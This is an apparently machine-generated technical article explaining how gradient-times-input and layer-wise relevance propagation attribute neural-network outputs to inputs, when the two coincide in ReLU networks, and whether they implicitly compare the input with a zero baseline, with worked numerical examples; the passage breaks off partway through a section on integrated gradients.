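# Gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation as comparisons with a zero input

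## Gradient-times-input, relevance propagation and baselines

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into one or more output numbers, such as a score for the label "rooster". Feature attribution explains one such output by giving every input number a score for how much it contributed. Gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two attribution methods from the mid-2010s that researchers still use. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, applied them to a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system from meteorology. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes experiments with gradient-times-input and a descendant of LRP on language models.

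### Networks and gradients

A feed-forward network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias term) and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In the notation of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron $j$ computes

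$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two neurons and $b_j$ is the bias term. The most important choice of $g$ for what follows is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero: $g(z) = \max(0, z)$. A whole network is this step nested inside itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write it as

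$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m,$$

with $\phi$ for the nonlinear function, and they point out that the convolutional layers of image networks fit the same formula.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

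For the input $(3, 1)$ the hidden neurons take the values 4 and 2, and the output is 6.

The gradient of the output lists its partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly and the others are held fixed. The chain rule gives all of them in one backward pass. Each derivative is a sum over the paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. A ReLU has slope 1 when its total is positive and slope 0 when its total is negative. At $(3,1)$ both hidden neurons are active, so both slopes are 1. Adding the paths through $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives a derivative of $1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 1$ for the first input and $2 \cdot 2 + (-1)(-1) = 5$ for the second.

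### Sensitivity and attribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning what a small change in an input would do. An attribution is supposed to measure something else, namely what the input has contributed to the output as it stands. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with an example from finance. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

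$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts invested, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper mistakenly prints the second contribution as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The second investment therefore ranks first by gradient but last by contribution. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient is about where the next dollar should go and the contributions are about where the final capital came from.

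With images, it is easier to confuse what would change a class's score with what is evidence for that class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A map of the gradient highlights the flowers because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would probably raise the rooster score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) similarly explains that derivatives indicate what would make an image more or less car-like, not what in the image is evidence of a car.

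Higgs and colleagues measured how closely sensitivity scores match attribution scores. Their forecasting network has three hidden ReLU layers and predicts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaos, from their values a short time earlier. They computed scores at 500 points for all nine pairs of input and output, and compared the sensitivity scores with those from gradient-times-input and several versions of LRP. The correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.02. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations rose to at most 0.35. Part of the reason is probably that they had centred each input on its mean, so inputs are often negative, and multiplying a gradient by a negative number flips its sign. The exact figures come from one small network, but they show that a sensitivity map can't be assumed to approximate an attribution map.

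### Gradient-times-input

Gradient-times-input gives feature $i$ the score

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the small network the scores are $3 \cdot 1 = 3$ and $1 \cdot 5 = 5$. In the investment model they are $105,000 and $10,000, which are exactly the contributions.

Raw gradient maps of image classifiers look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved these maps substantially, and Ancona and colleagues say the method was originally meant to make them sharper. But sharpness is weak evidence that a map reflects what the classifier uses. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, because an edge between black and white in the image can produce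 an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

Smilkov and colleagues also mention a better argument for multiplying by the input, based on linear models. If $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, it makes sense to treat $w_i x_i$ as the contribution of feature $i$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add that practitioners already inspect these products when they debug linear models, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network. This makes gradient-times-input a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't establish what the product means in a nonlinear model, because the slope at $x$ may not hold anywhere else.

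### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, started from the output value and not from its slope. They saw no direct relationship between $f(x)$ and the derivative at the same point, and concluded that derivatives at the input could not do the job they had in mind. They wanted to split the output into a sum of pixel scores, or relevances, in which a positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. Their main requirement was conservation, the property that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer:

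$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{j \in \text{layer } l+1} R_j = \sum_{i \in \text{layer } l} R_i = \dots = \sum_{d \in \text{inputs}} R_d.$$

Conservation by itself leaves far too much freedom. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that satisfies it perfectly but gives every input a share with the same sign as the output, so that no pixel could ever count against the prediction. What does the work is the rule for sharing. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output value $f(x)$. The procedure then moves backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what they fed into it:

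$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) calls this basic rule by its now common name, LRP-0. The fraction becomes very large when $z_j$ is close to zero, so Bach and colleagues proposed a second version, LRP-epsilon, which adds a small constant with the same sign as $z_j$ to the denominator. LRP also includes rules that favour positive contributions over negative ones, which can give quite different scores.

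In the small network, the output of 6 is the sum of 8 from $h_1$ and −2 from $h_2$, so those are the relevances of the two hidden neurons. The total inside $h_1$ is 4, made up of 3 from the first input, 2 from the second and −1 from the bias term, so its relevance of 8 splits into 6, 4 and −2. The total inside $h_2$ is 2, made up of 3 from the first input and −1 from the second, so its relevance of −2 splits into −3 and 1. The relevance of the first input is therefore $6 - 3 = 3$, and that of the second is $4 + 1 = 5$.

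These are the gradient-times-input scores again, and the match holds in every ReLU network as long as the denominators include the bias terms and the stabilising constant is negligible. The scores add up to 8, however, while the output is 6. The other −2 went to the bias term of $h_1$. Bach and colleagues give the general formula: the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive

$$R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right),$$

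and the bias term absorbs the rest, or injects extra relevance when the fraction is negative. Conservation in the strict sense thus requires a network without bias terms, or a ledger in which the bias terms have entries of their own. A user can also spread the leftover relevance over the inputs, an option that Bach and colleagues allow for.

### Why a contribution seems to need a comparison

The first investment contributed $105,000 only if the alternative was to invest nothing. Suppose the investor would have kept $95,000 in it anyway, and was deciding only whether to add the last $5,000 and put $1,000 in the second. Compared with that alternative, the first investment contributed $5,250 and the second $10,000. The ranking flips even though the model, the input and the arithmetic haven't changed.

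Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to how people assign blame. When people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. This comparison is difficult for a neural network because, as Ancona and colleagues note, features can't be removed from current architectures without retraining. The usual remedy is to represent absent features with values from a reference input $x'$, called the baseline. A black image is a common choice for photographs.

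Once there is a baseline, there is also a natural total for the scores to reach. An attribution method satisfies completeness when

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Conservation requires attributions to sum to the model's output, while completeness requires them to sum to the difference between that output and the output at the baseline. Wang and colleagues list the two as names for a single property, but they coincide only when the output at the baseline is zero.

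Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, satisfies completeness by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ shows why the slope needs to be averaged between the baseline and the input. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient-times-input gives the model's only feature a score of zero. Integrated gradients, which takes this average, gives it a score of 1 with a baseline of zero, matching the full rise.

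DeepLIFT reaches the same total in a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the baseline through the network first, record what every neuron does, and then share out differences from those recorded values. In the form that Ancona and colleagues give it, with $z'_{ij}$ for the value of $z_{ij}$ on the baseline, the rule is

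$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} - z'_{ij}}{\sum_k (z_{kj} - z'_{kj})}\, R_j,$$

starting from $f(x) - f(x')$ at the output. The formula looks much like LRP-0 with a subtraction everywhere. One consequence is that the bias terms cancel, since they are the same for both inputs, and so they receive nothing.

For the small network at $(3, 1)$ the methods give these scores:

| Method | Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
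|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | none supplied | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| LRP-0 | none supplied | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT | (0, 0) | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | (3, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree here because the network is so simple. In larger networks they can differ, although Ancona and colleagues found them highly correlated in most of their tests. Changing the baseline changes both methods' scores. With the baseline $(3, 0)$, the first input scores zero because it equals its reference value. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje accept this dependence on the baseline and advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use an all-zero image for handwritten digits, whose background is zero, and typical letter frequencies or shuffled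 sequences for DNA.

Gradient-times-input and LRP need only a network and an input, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline. Higgs and colleagues therefore class them as "implicit-baseline" methods, on the view that any reference comes from the formula or the propagation rule. Bach and colleagues described LRP differently, counting it as an advantage that LRP, unlike a Taylor expansion, needs no second point besides the input image. Yet earlier in the same paper they set out to explain a prediction relative to the state of greatest uncertainty, where the classifier's output is zero, which is a comparison. Some current work uses an explicit reference, such as *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains image models with an LRP rule rewritten relative to that reference.

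The disagreement is about what, if anything, gradient-times-input and LRP compare the input with, and it matters to anyone who reads their scores as contributions. If the formulas contain a hidden baseline, the reader has accepted a comparison without choosing it, and a different baseline might have reversed the ranking. If they contain no baseline, it is unclear in what sense the scores are contributions.

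## Why the two methods agree in ReLU networks

The two methods gave the small network the same scores, and three groups proved in 2016 and 2017 that the scores match in every ReLU network. Researchers who disagree about what the scores mean still accept this result. The match isn't obvious from the methods' definitions, and Bach and colleagues presented LRP as different from partial derivatives, partly because its rules don't need differentiable activation functions.

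### The cancellation argument

The proof by Shrikumar and colleagues takes a few lines of algebra. Consider three consecutive layers, with neuron $i$ in the lowest, neuron $j$ in the middle and the output neuron $k$ at the top. Without the small stabilising constant, LRP passes relevance down in two steps:

$$R_j = \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

Substituting the expression for $R_j$ into the expression for $R_i$ gives

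$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k.$$

The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own value, so $R_k$ cancels $z_k$. In the middle layer, an active ReLU passes its total on unchanged, so $x_j$ cancels $z_j$. An inactive ReLU has $x_j = 0$ and drops out of the sum. That leaves

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, w_{jk}.$$

By the chain rule, the remaining sum over paths through active neurons is the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$, so $R_i$ is the input times the gradient. In a deeper network, each extra layer adds one activation to the numerator and one total to the denominator, and these also cancel.

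### A worked example

The following network will serve as the running example from here on:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the hidden neurons take the values 2 and 1, and the output is 5. Both hidden neurons are active, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$ and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 1$. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives the scores $(6, 1)$.

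LRP-0 starts with the output of 5 and gives 4 to $h_1$ and 1 to $h_2$. The total inside $h_1$ is 2, made up of 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias term. The total inside $h_2$ is 1, made up of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. Each hidden neuron shares out its relevance in those proportions:

| Recipient | Share from $h_1$ | Share from $h_2$ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
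| $x_2$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bias term of $h_1$ | −2 | none | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The share that $x_1$ gets from $h_1$ shows the cancellation. The relevance of $h_1$ is its weight of 2 times its activation of 2. Dividing by the total, which is also 2, cancels the activation and leaves the input of 2 times the two weights on the path, 1 and 2.

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) give an independent proof that accounts for bias terms by treating each one as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In the running example, this input feeds into $h_1$ with weight −1, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is −2. Because the input equals 1, its gradient-times-input score is also −2. The two methods therefore agree on the bias term as well as on the real inputs. Klaus-Robert Müller also co-authored the original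 LRP paper, so the result did not come only from LRP's critics.

Kindermans and colleagues used the equivalence to interpret an experiment. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and added increasing amounts of random noise. The LRP map was very crisp without noise and became worse as the noise increased, while the raw gradient map stayed quite stable. They attributed part of the crispness to the zero-valued pixels, since multiplying by the input removes anything the gradient shows there. The comparison rests on a few heatmaps judged by eye, but it suggests that the doubt about the source of sharpness in gradient-times-input maps applies equally to LRP-0.

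### The general formula

Ancona and colleagues proved a more general result that covers other activation functions too. Ordinary backpropagation computes the derivative for neuron $i$ from the derivatives for the neurons above it:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\; g'(z_j)\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

Now replace the slope $g'(z_j)$ of each activation function with the ratio of the neuron's output to its total:

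$$m_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\; \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\; m_j, \qquad m = 1 \text{ at the output neuron}.$$

The number $m_i$ is a modified gradient. (Ancona and colleagues write the ratio as $f(z)/z$, where $f$ is the activation function.) They state in their Proposition 1 that LRP-epsilon scores each input as its value times its modified gradient, $R_i = x_i m_i$, provided the stabilising constant is negligible.

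The proof is by induction from the output downwards. At the output neuron the relevance is the neuron's own value and $m = 1$, so the formula holds. Suppose it holds for every neuron $j$ in some layer, so that $R_j = x_j m_j = g(z_j)\, m_j$. Then the LRP rule gives each neuron in the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; g(z_j)\, m_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\, m_j = x_i m_i.$$

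The formula therefore holds one layer further down, and by repetition it holds at the inputs.

For a ReLU the ratio is $z/z = 1$ when the total is positive and $0/z = 0$ when it is negative. These are also the slopes of the ReLU, so the modified gradient is the ordinary gradient, and LRP-epsilon gives the same scores as gradient-times-input. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), which is about a training technique that keeps weights small, uses the identity $g(z) = g'(z)\,z$ to prove that the output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals the sum of each input times the output's derivative with respect to it. For ReLU networks, the identity gives the direct relationship between output and derivative that Bach and colleagues had found missing.

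Later work on LRP reached the same formula in other ways. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, writes a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor. It then derives how these factors pass from layer to layer under LRP-gamma, a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and describes the result as a smooth variant of the chain rule. Setting the extra weight to zero turns the review's equation into the recursion for $m_i$ above. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the relevance in two neighbouring layers is activation times gradient, and derives the LRP rule from that assumption.

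### What the result depends on

Taking the stabilising constant to zero matters whenever a neuron's total is close to zero. In the running example, at the input $(2, 1.99)$, the neuron $h_2$ is barely active, with a value of 0.01, and the gradient-times-input scores are $(6, 1.99)$. At $(2, 2.01)$ the neuron is off, the gradient is $(2, 2)$, and the scores are $(4, 4.02)$, although the output has moved only from 5.99 to 6.02. The LRP-0 scores make the same jump because, just before $h_2$ switches off, its relevance of 0.01 splits into 2 for the first input and −1.99 for the second.

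With a constant of 0.01, the denominator in $h_2$ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 and these shares halve, so the scores at $(2, 1.99)$ become roughly $(5, 3)$. LRP-epsilon thus softens the jump, at the price of no longer matching gradient-times-input. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* points out that LRP does not multiply its backward signal by a discontinuous function. This is true of the rule as written, but it gives LRP-0 no protection against jumps, since dividing by $z_j$ brings them back. (The paper's main heatmaps use a different LRP rule.)

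A large constant changes the scores everywhere. With a constant of 1 in every denominator, the running example at $(2, 1)$ gives about $(3.06, 0.69)$ instead of $(6, 1)$, so the scores shrink and the ratio between them falls from 6 to 4.4. Whether a constant is small depends on the size of the totals in the network, and researchers have used very different values. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* includes tests with 0.01 and 100. Arras and colleagues regard the constant as somewhat arbitrary and prefer the gradient form, which has no fraction in linear layers and so needs no stabiliser there.

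For the two methods to agree, the denominators must include the bias terms. If the rule leaves them out, $h_1$ divides its relevance of 4 between the two inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, and the scores become about $(4.67, 0.33)$. These scores have the possible advantage of adding up to the output of 5, but they no longer equal the gradient-times-input scores. Current software tends to include the bias terms, as the proofs require. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a package for the Julia language, defines LRP-0 with the bias term in the denominator. So do Koenen and Wright (2023) in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, where they state the equivalence when they introduce the rule.

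Image networks often contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The derivative is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others, so LRP must give all the relevance to the largest value for the two methods to agree. Bach and colleagues get this result by treating the maximum as the limit of a family of averages, in which each value receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its $p$-th power. For values of 4 and 3, the larger one gets 57% of the relevance when $p = 1$, 95% when $p = 10$, and all of it as $p$ goes to infinity. The two methods would therefore disagree in an implementation that used $p = 1$. Average pooling needs no special treatment because it is linear.

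For the two methods to agree, both must also start from the class score before the softmax, the function that usually ends a classifier and turns the scores for all classes into probabilities. Suppose we add a sigmoid, the two-class version of a softmax, to the running example. It turns the output of 5 into a probability of 0.993. If LRP starts with that probability and ignores the sigmoid when propagating back to the inputs, the inputs score about $(1.19, 0.20)$. Gradient-times-input for the probability gives about $(0.040, 0.007)$, because the sigmoid is almost flat at 5. The LRP scores are about 30 times larger, although the ratio between the two inputs' scores is the same. With a softmax over several classes, the derivative also depends on the other classes' scores, so even the ratio can change. Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. both start from the score before the final function.

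Finally, the equivalence requires LRP to use the basic rule in every layer, but practitioners often mix rules when working with images. Julia-XAI lists LRP-0 as common in upper layers and LRP-epsilon as common in middle layers, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* recommends LRP-gamma for the lower convolutional layers. A heatmap labeled "LRP" may therefore come from several rules, in which case the equivalence covers only part of the backward pass. The proofs also leave out layers that multiply activations together, such as attention layers in language models, which need their own rules.

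### Activation functions for which the methods differ

Shrikumar and colleagues state their result for networks in which all activations are "piecewise linear". That is too broad, although the proof itself is sound, because it deals only with ReLU. The general formula shows what the activation function has to satisfy:

$$\frac{g(z)}{z} = g'(z) \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0 \text{ where } g \text{ has a slope}.$$

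The derivative of the ratio $g(z)/z$ is $(z\,g'(z) - g(z))/z^2$, which is zero when this condition holds. So for a continuous activation function, the ratio is constant on each side of zero, and the graph is two straight lines that meet at the origin. ReLU has this form, as do variants that give negative totals a small slope, including the parametric ReLU that Shrikumar and colleagues used in their network for DNA sequences.

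The agreement doesn't extend to hard tanh, even though it is also piecewise linear. Hard tanh equals $z$ between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range, and the flat pieces don't pass through the origin when extended. At $z = 2$ it outputs 1, so the ratio of output to input is 0.5 while the slope is 0. LRP therefore passes relevance down through the neuron, while gradient-times-input passes none.

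Geometrically, $g'(z)$ is the slope of the curve at $z$, and $g(z)/z$ is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. The two can be very far apart:

| Activation function | Total $z$ | Ratio $g(z)/z$ | Slope $g'(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard tanh | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| SiLU, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$ | −2 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
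| Sigmoid | 0.01 | about 50 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$ | 0.01 | about 70 | 0.50 |

The extreme values in the last two rows arise because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero and a softplus outputs about 0.69. For small totals, the ratio is therefore roughly a fixed number divided by $z$, and only the stabiliser limits its size. The ratio also changes sign with $z$, so two sigmoid neurons with totals of 0.01 and −0.01 pass relevance down with factors of about 50 and −50, even though their outputs, 0.5025 and 0.4975, are nearly identical. If an activation function is zero at zero, as tanh is, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, and Ancona and colleagues note that it approaches the slope at zero as $z$ shrinks.

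The sigmoid neuron's output includes a constant 0.5 that does not come from its inputs, but the LRP rule attributes it to them as relevance. Subtracting this constant first would give $(0.5025 - 0.5)/0.01 = 0.25$, which is very close to the true slope. DeepLIFT does a similar subtraction using its recorded baseline values.

Ancona and colleagues found the problem in trained networks too. They trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits, one with two fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons and one with convolutional layers, each in four versions that used ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or softplus. All eight reached between 97.9% and 99.1% accuracy on test images. With sigmoid and softplus, LRP-epsilon concentrated the scores on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful maps.

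They also tested the methods numerically. For each image, they picked random sets of pixels, added up each set's attribution scores, and measured how much the output changed when they set those pixels to zero. They drew 100 sets of each size per image and averaged the correlation between the summed scores and the output changes over about a thousand images. LRP-epsilon and gradient-times-input performed identically in the ReLU networks, as the proof requires, and LRP-epsilon did badly with sigmoid and softplus. The test treats setting a pixel to zero as removing it, so its results depend on an assumption about what an attribution should measure. But the collapse onto a few pixels is visible in the maps without this assumption.

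Ancona and colleagues speculate that large ratios near zero are responsible. The arithmetic makes this a likely explanation, though they don't report how often the totals in their networks were close to zero. The failure doesn't count against LRP as its inventors proposed it, because Bach and colleagues justified the basic rule specifically for tanh and ReLU, as increasing functions that are zero at zero. Sigmoid and softplus are not zero at zero.

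Softplus also complicates a later attempt to derive the equivalence differently. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expresses each method as a way of sharing out the terms of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a polynomial around a chosen point. LRP-epsilon and gradient-times-input get the same formula, a single first-order term for each input. Because ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, the paper replaces ReLU with softplus, which is smooth. But near zero, softplus is one of the functions for which the two methods differ most. A sharper version, $\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$ with a large $\beta$, confines the discrepancy to a narrow range around zero. The shared formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for ReLU networks, though it isn't exact for softplus networks.

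Many current language models use SiLU or the similar GELU. Both functions are zero at zero, so the ratio of output to input $z$ stays bounded. For SiLU, this ratio is the sigmoid of $z$, which always lies between 0 and 1. But the ratio isn't the slope, and the two have opposite signs when $z$ is sufficiently negative. In these layers, LRP-epsilon is therefore still the activation times a modified gradient, but it no longer matches ordinary gradient-times-input.

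Ancona and colleagues showed that a few lines of code are enough to replace the slope of an activation function $g$ with the ratio $g(z)/z$, after which the standard gradient routine computes LRP. Arras and colleagues get the same effect by rewriting the activation as $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ and treating the bracket as a constant during differentiation, so the output stays the same but the derivative becomes the ratio. The documentation of LXT, a library for applying LRP to language models, describes a similar replacement for SiLU in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, which keeps the ordinary function in the forward pass and modifies the gradient in the backward pass.

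## The view that both methods compare the input with zero

LRP-0 and gradient-times-input give the same scores in a ReLU network, so if one of them has a hidden baseline there, the other does too. Several groups have concluded that both have one and that it is zero.

### The case for a hidden zero

Ancona and colleagues think that multiplying by the input not only sharpens heatmaps but also turns a measure of sensitivity into an attribution relative to a baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply a kind of average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's difference from its baseline value. Gradient-times-input and LRP-0 multiply by $x_i$, which is the same factor with $x'_i = 0$.

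The scores also behave as if zero were the baseline. With integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero. With gradient-times-input or LRP-0, a feature scores zero whenever its value is zero, regardless of the slope. If the implicit baseline were a nonzero number $c$, a feature with value $c$ should score zero, but it scores $c$ times the slope. In a linear model, the product $w_i x_i$ is the amount by which the output falls when feature $i$ is set to zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare reduce to this product in the linear case.

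They also suggest that zero might be a fair reference because an all-zero input produces an output of zero for every class if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions are zero at zero. They report, without giving figures, that the output is often near zero even with bias terms. They call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue more generally that every measurement needs a baseline and that people often leave it unstated, as when they give a car's speed without adding that it is relative to the road. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise hold that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, whether or not the user picks it. Higgs and colleagues class both methods as "implicit-baseline" and take the reference to be an all-zero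 input for gradient-times-input and, in ReLU networks, for LRP-epsilon.

"Implicit zero baseline" can mean at least three things: that the scores estimate what would happen if the input were set to zero, that LRP equals DeepLIFT with every reference activation at zero, or that gradient-times-input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. These claims are true under different conditions, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from substituting one for another without checking those conditions.

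### Estimating the effect of a zero input

A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a function with its tangent at one point. Following the tangent at the actual input $x$ all the way to zero gives

$$f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx f(x) - f(0).$$

On this view, each score estimates how far the output would fall if that feature went to zero, and the sum of the scores estimates the fall if all the features did. Shrikumar and colleagues read gradient-times-input this way in 2016, and Higgs and colleagues use the same approximation. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states this reading as a theorem and extends it to LRP-epsilon in ReLU networks through that method's equivalence to gradient-times-input.

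As an estimate, this is always available wherever the gradient exists. Whether it is a good estimate is another matter. Here is how it does on the running example at $(2, 1)$, where the scores are $(6, 1)$ and the output is 5:

| Change to the input | Fall according to the scores | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Set $x_2$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 7 | 5 |

Near $(2, 1)$ the network computes $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$. Between that input and the origin, this tangent falls by 7, from 5 to −2. The network's actual output falls only to 0, because $h_1$ switches off before the input reaches the origin. For a single feature set to zero, Ancona and colleagues write the actual fall as the feature's value times the average slope as that feature alone rises from zero to its value. For $x_1$ this average is 2.5, while the slope at the input is 3.

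This network outputs exactly 0 at the zero input, so zero is a fully neutral baseline by Ancona and colleagues' standard, yet the scores still miss the difference by 2. A neutral output makes a baseline more attractive, but the tangent can still be inaccurate.

The estimate can also miss an effect completely. For the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, changing the input from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient-times-input score at $x = 2$ is 0 because the function is flat there. LRP-0 also gives the input a score of 0 and assigns the whole relevance of 1 to the output neuron's bias term.

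Shrikumar and colleagues give a similar example with two inputs, both equal to −1. The output is 0.1, and it would be 0.5 if both inputs were zero. Gradient-times-input gives both inputs a score of zero because the ReLU they feed into is off. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline divides the difference of −0.4 into about −0.13 and −0.27. Shrikumar and colleagues, who first described gradient-times-input as an estimate of the effect of a zero input, therefore also argued that the estimate is often bad.

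Adding higher-order terms, the usual way to improve a Taylor approximation, can help in smooth networks but not in ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear around almost every input, so all the higher-order terms at $x$ are zero. The error comes entirely from neurons that switch on or off between the origin and $x$, and the derivatives at $x$ don't reflect these switches. For the flat function at $x = 2$, a Taylor series of any order still predicts no change.

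A Taylor expansion around zero is something else, although the two are easy to mix up. It takes the gradient at the origin:

$$f(x) \approx f(0) + \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(0)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both expansions compare the input with zero, but gradient-times-input uses the slope at the input, while the expansion around the origin uses the slope at zero. For the flat function at $x = 2$, the slope at the origin is 1, so the expansion around the origin predicts a difference of 2. Gradient-times-input gives 0, and the true difference is 1. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe gradient-times-input as the first-order term of the expansion around the origin, when it comes from the expansion around the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the expansion around the origin usually doesn't exist, because a zero input puts every neuron at the kink in its activation function.

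### Integrated gradients with one step

Cui and Fan connect gradient-times-input to zero by a different route. Software can't usually compute the integral in integrated gradients exactly, so it adds up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$A_i \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

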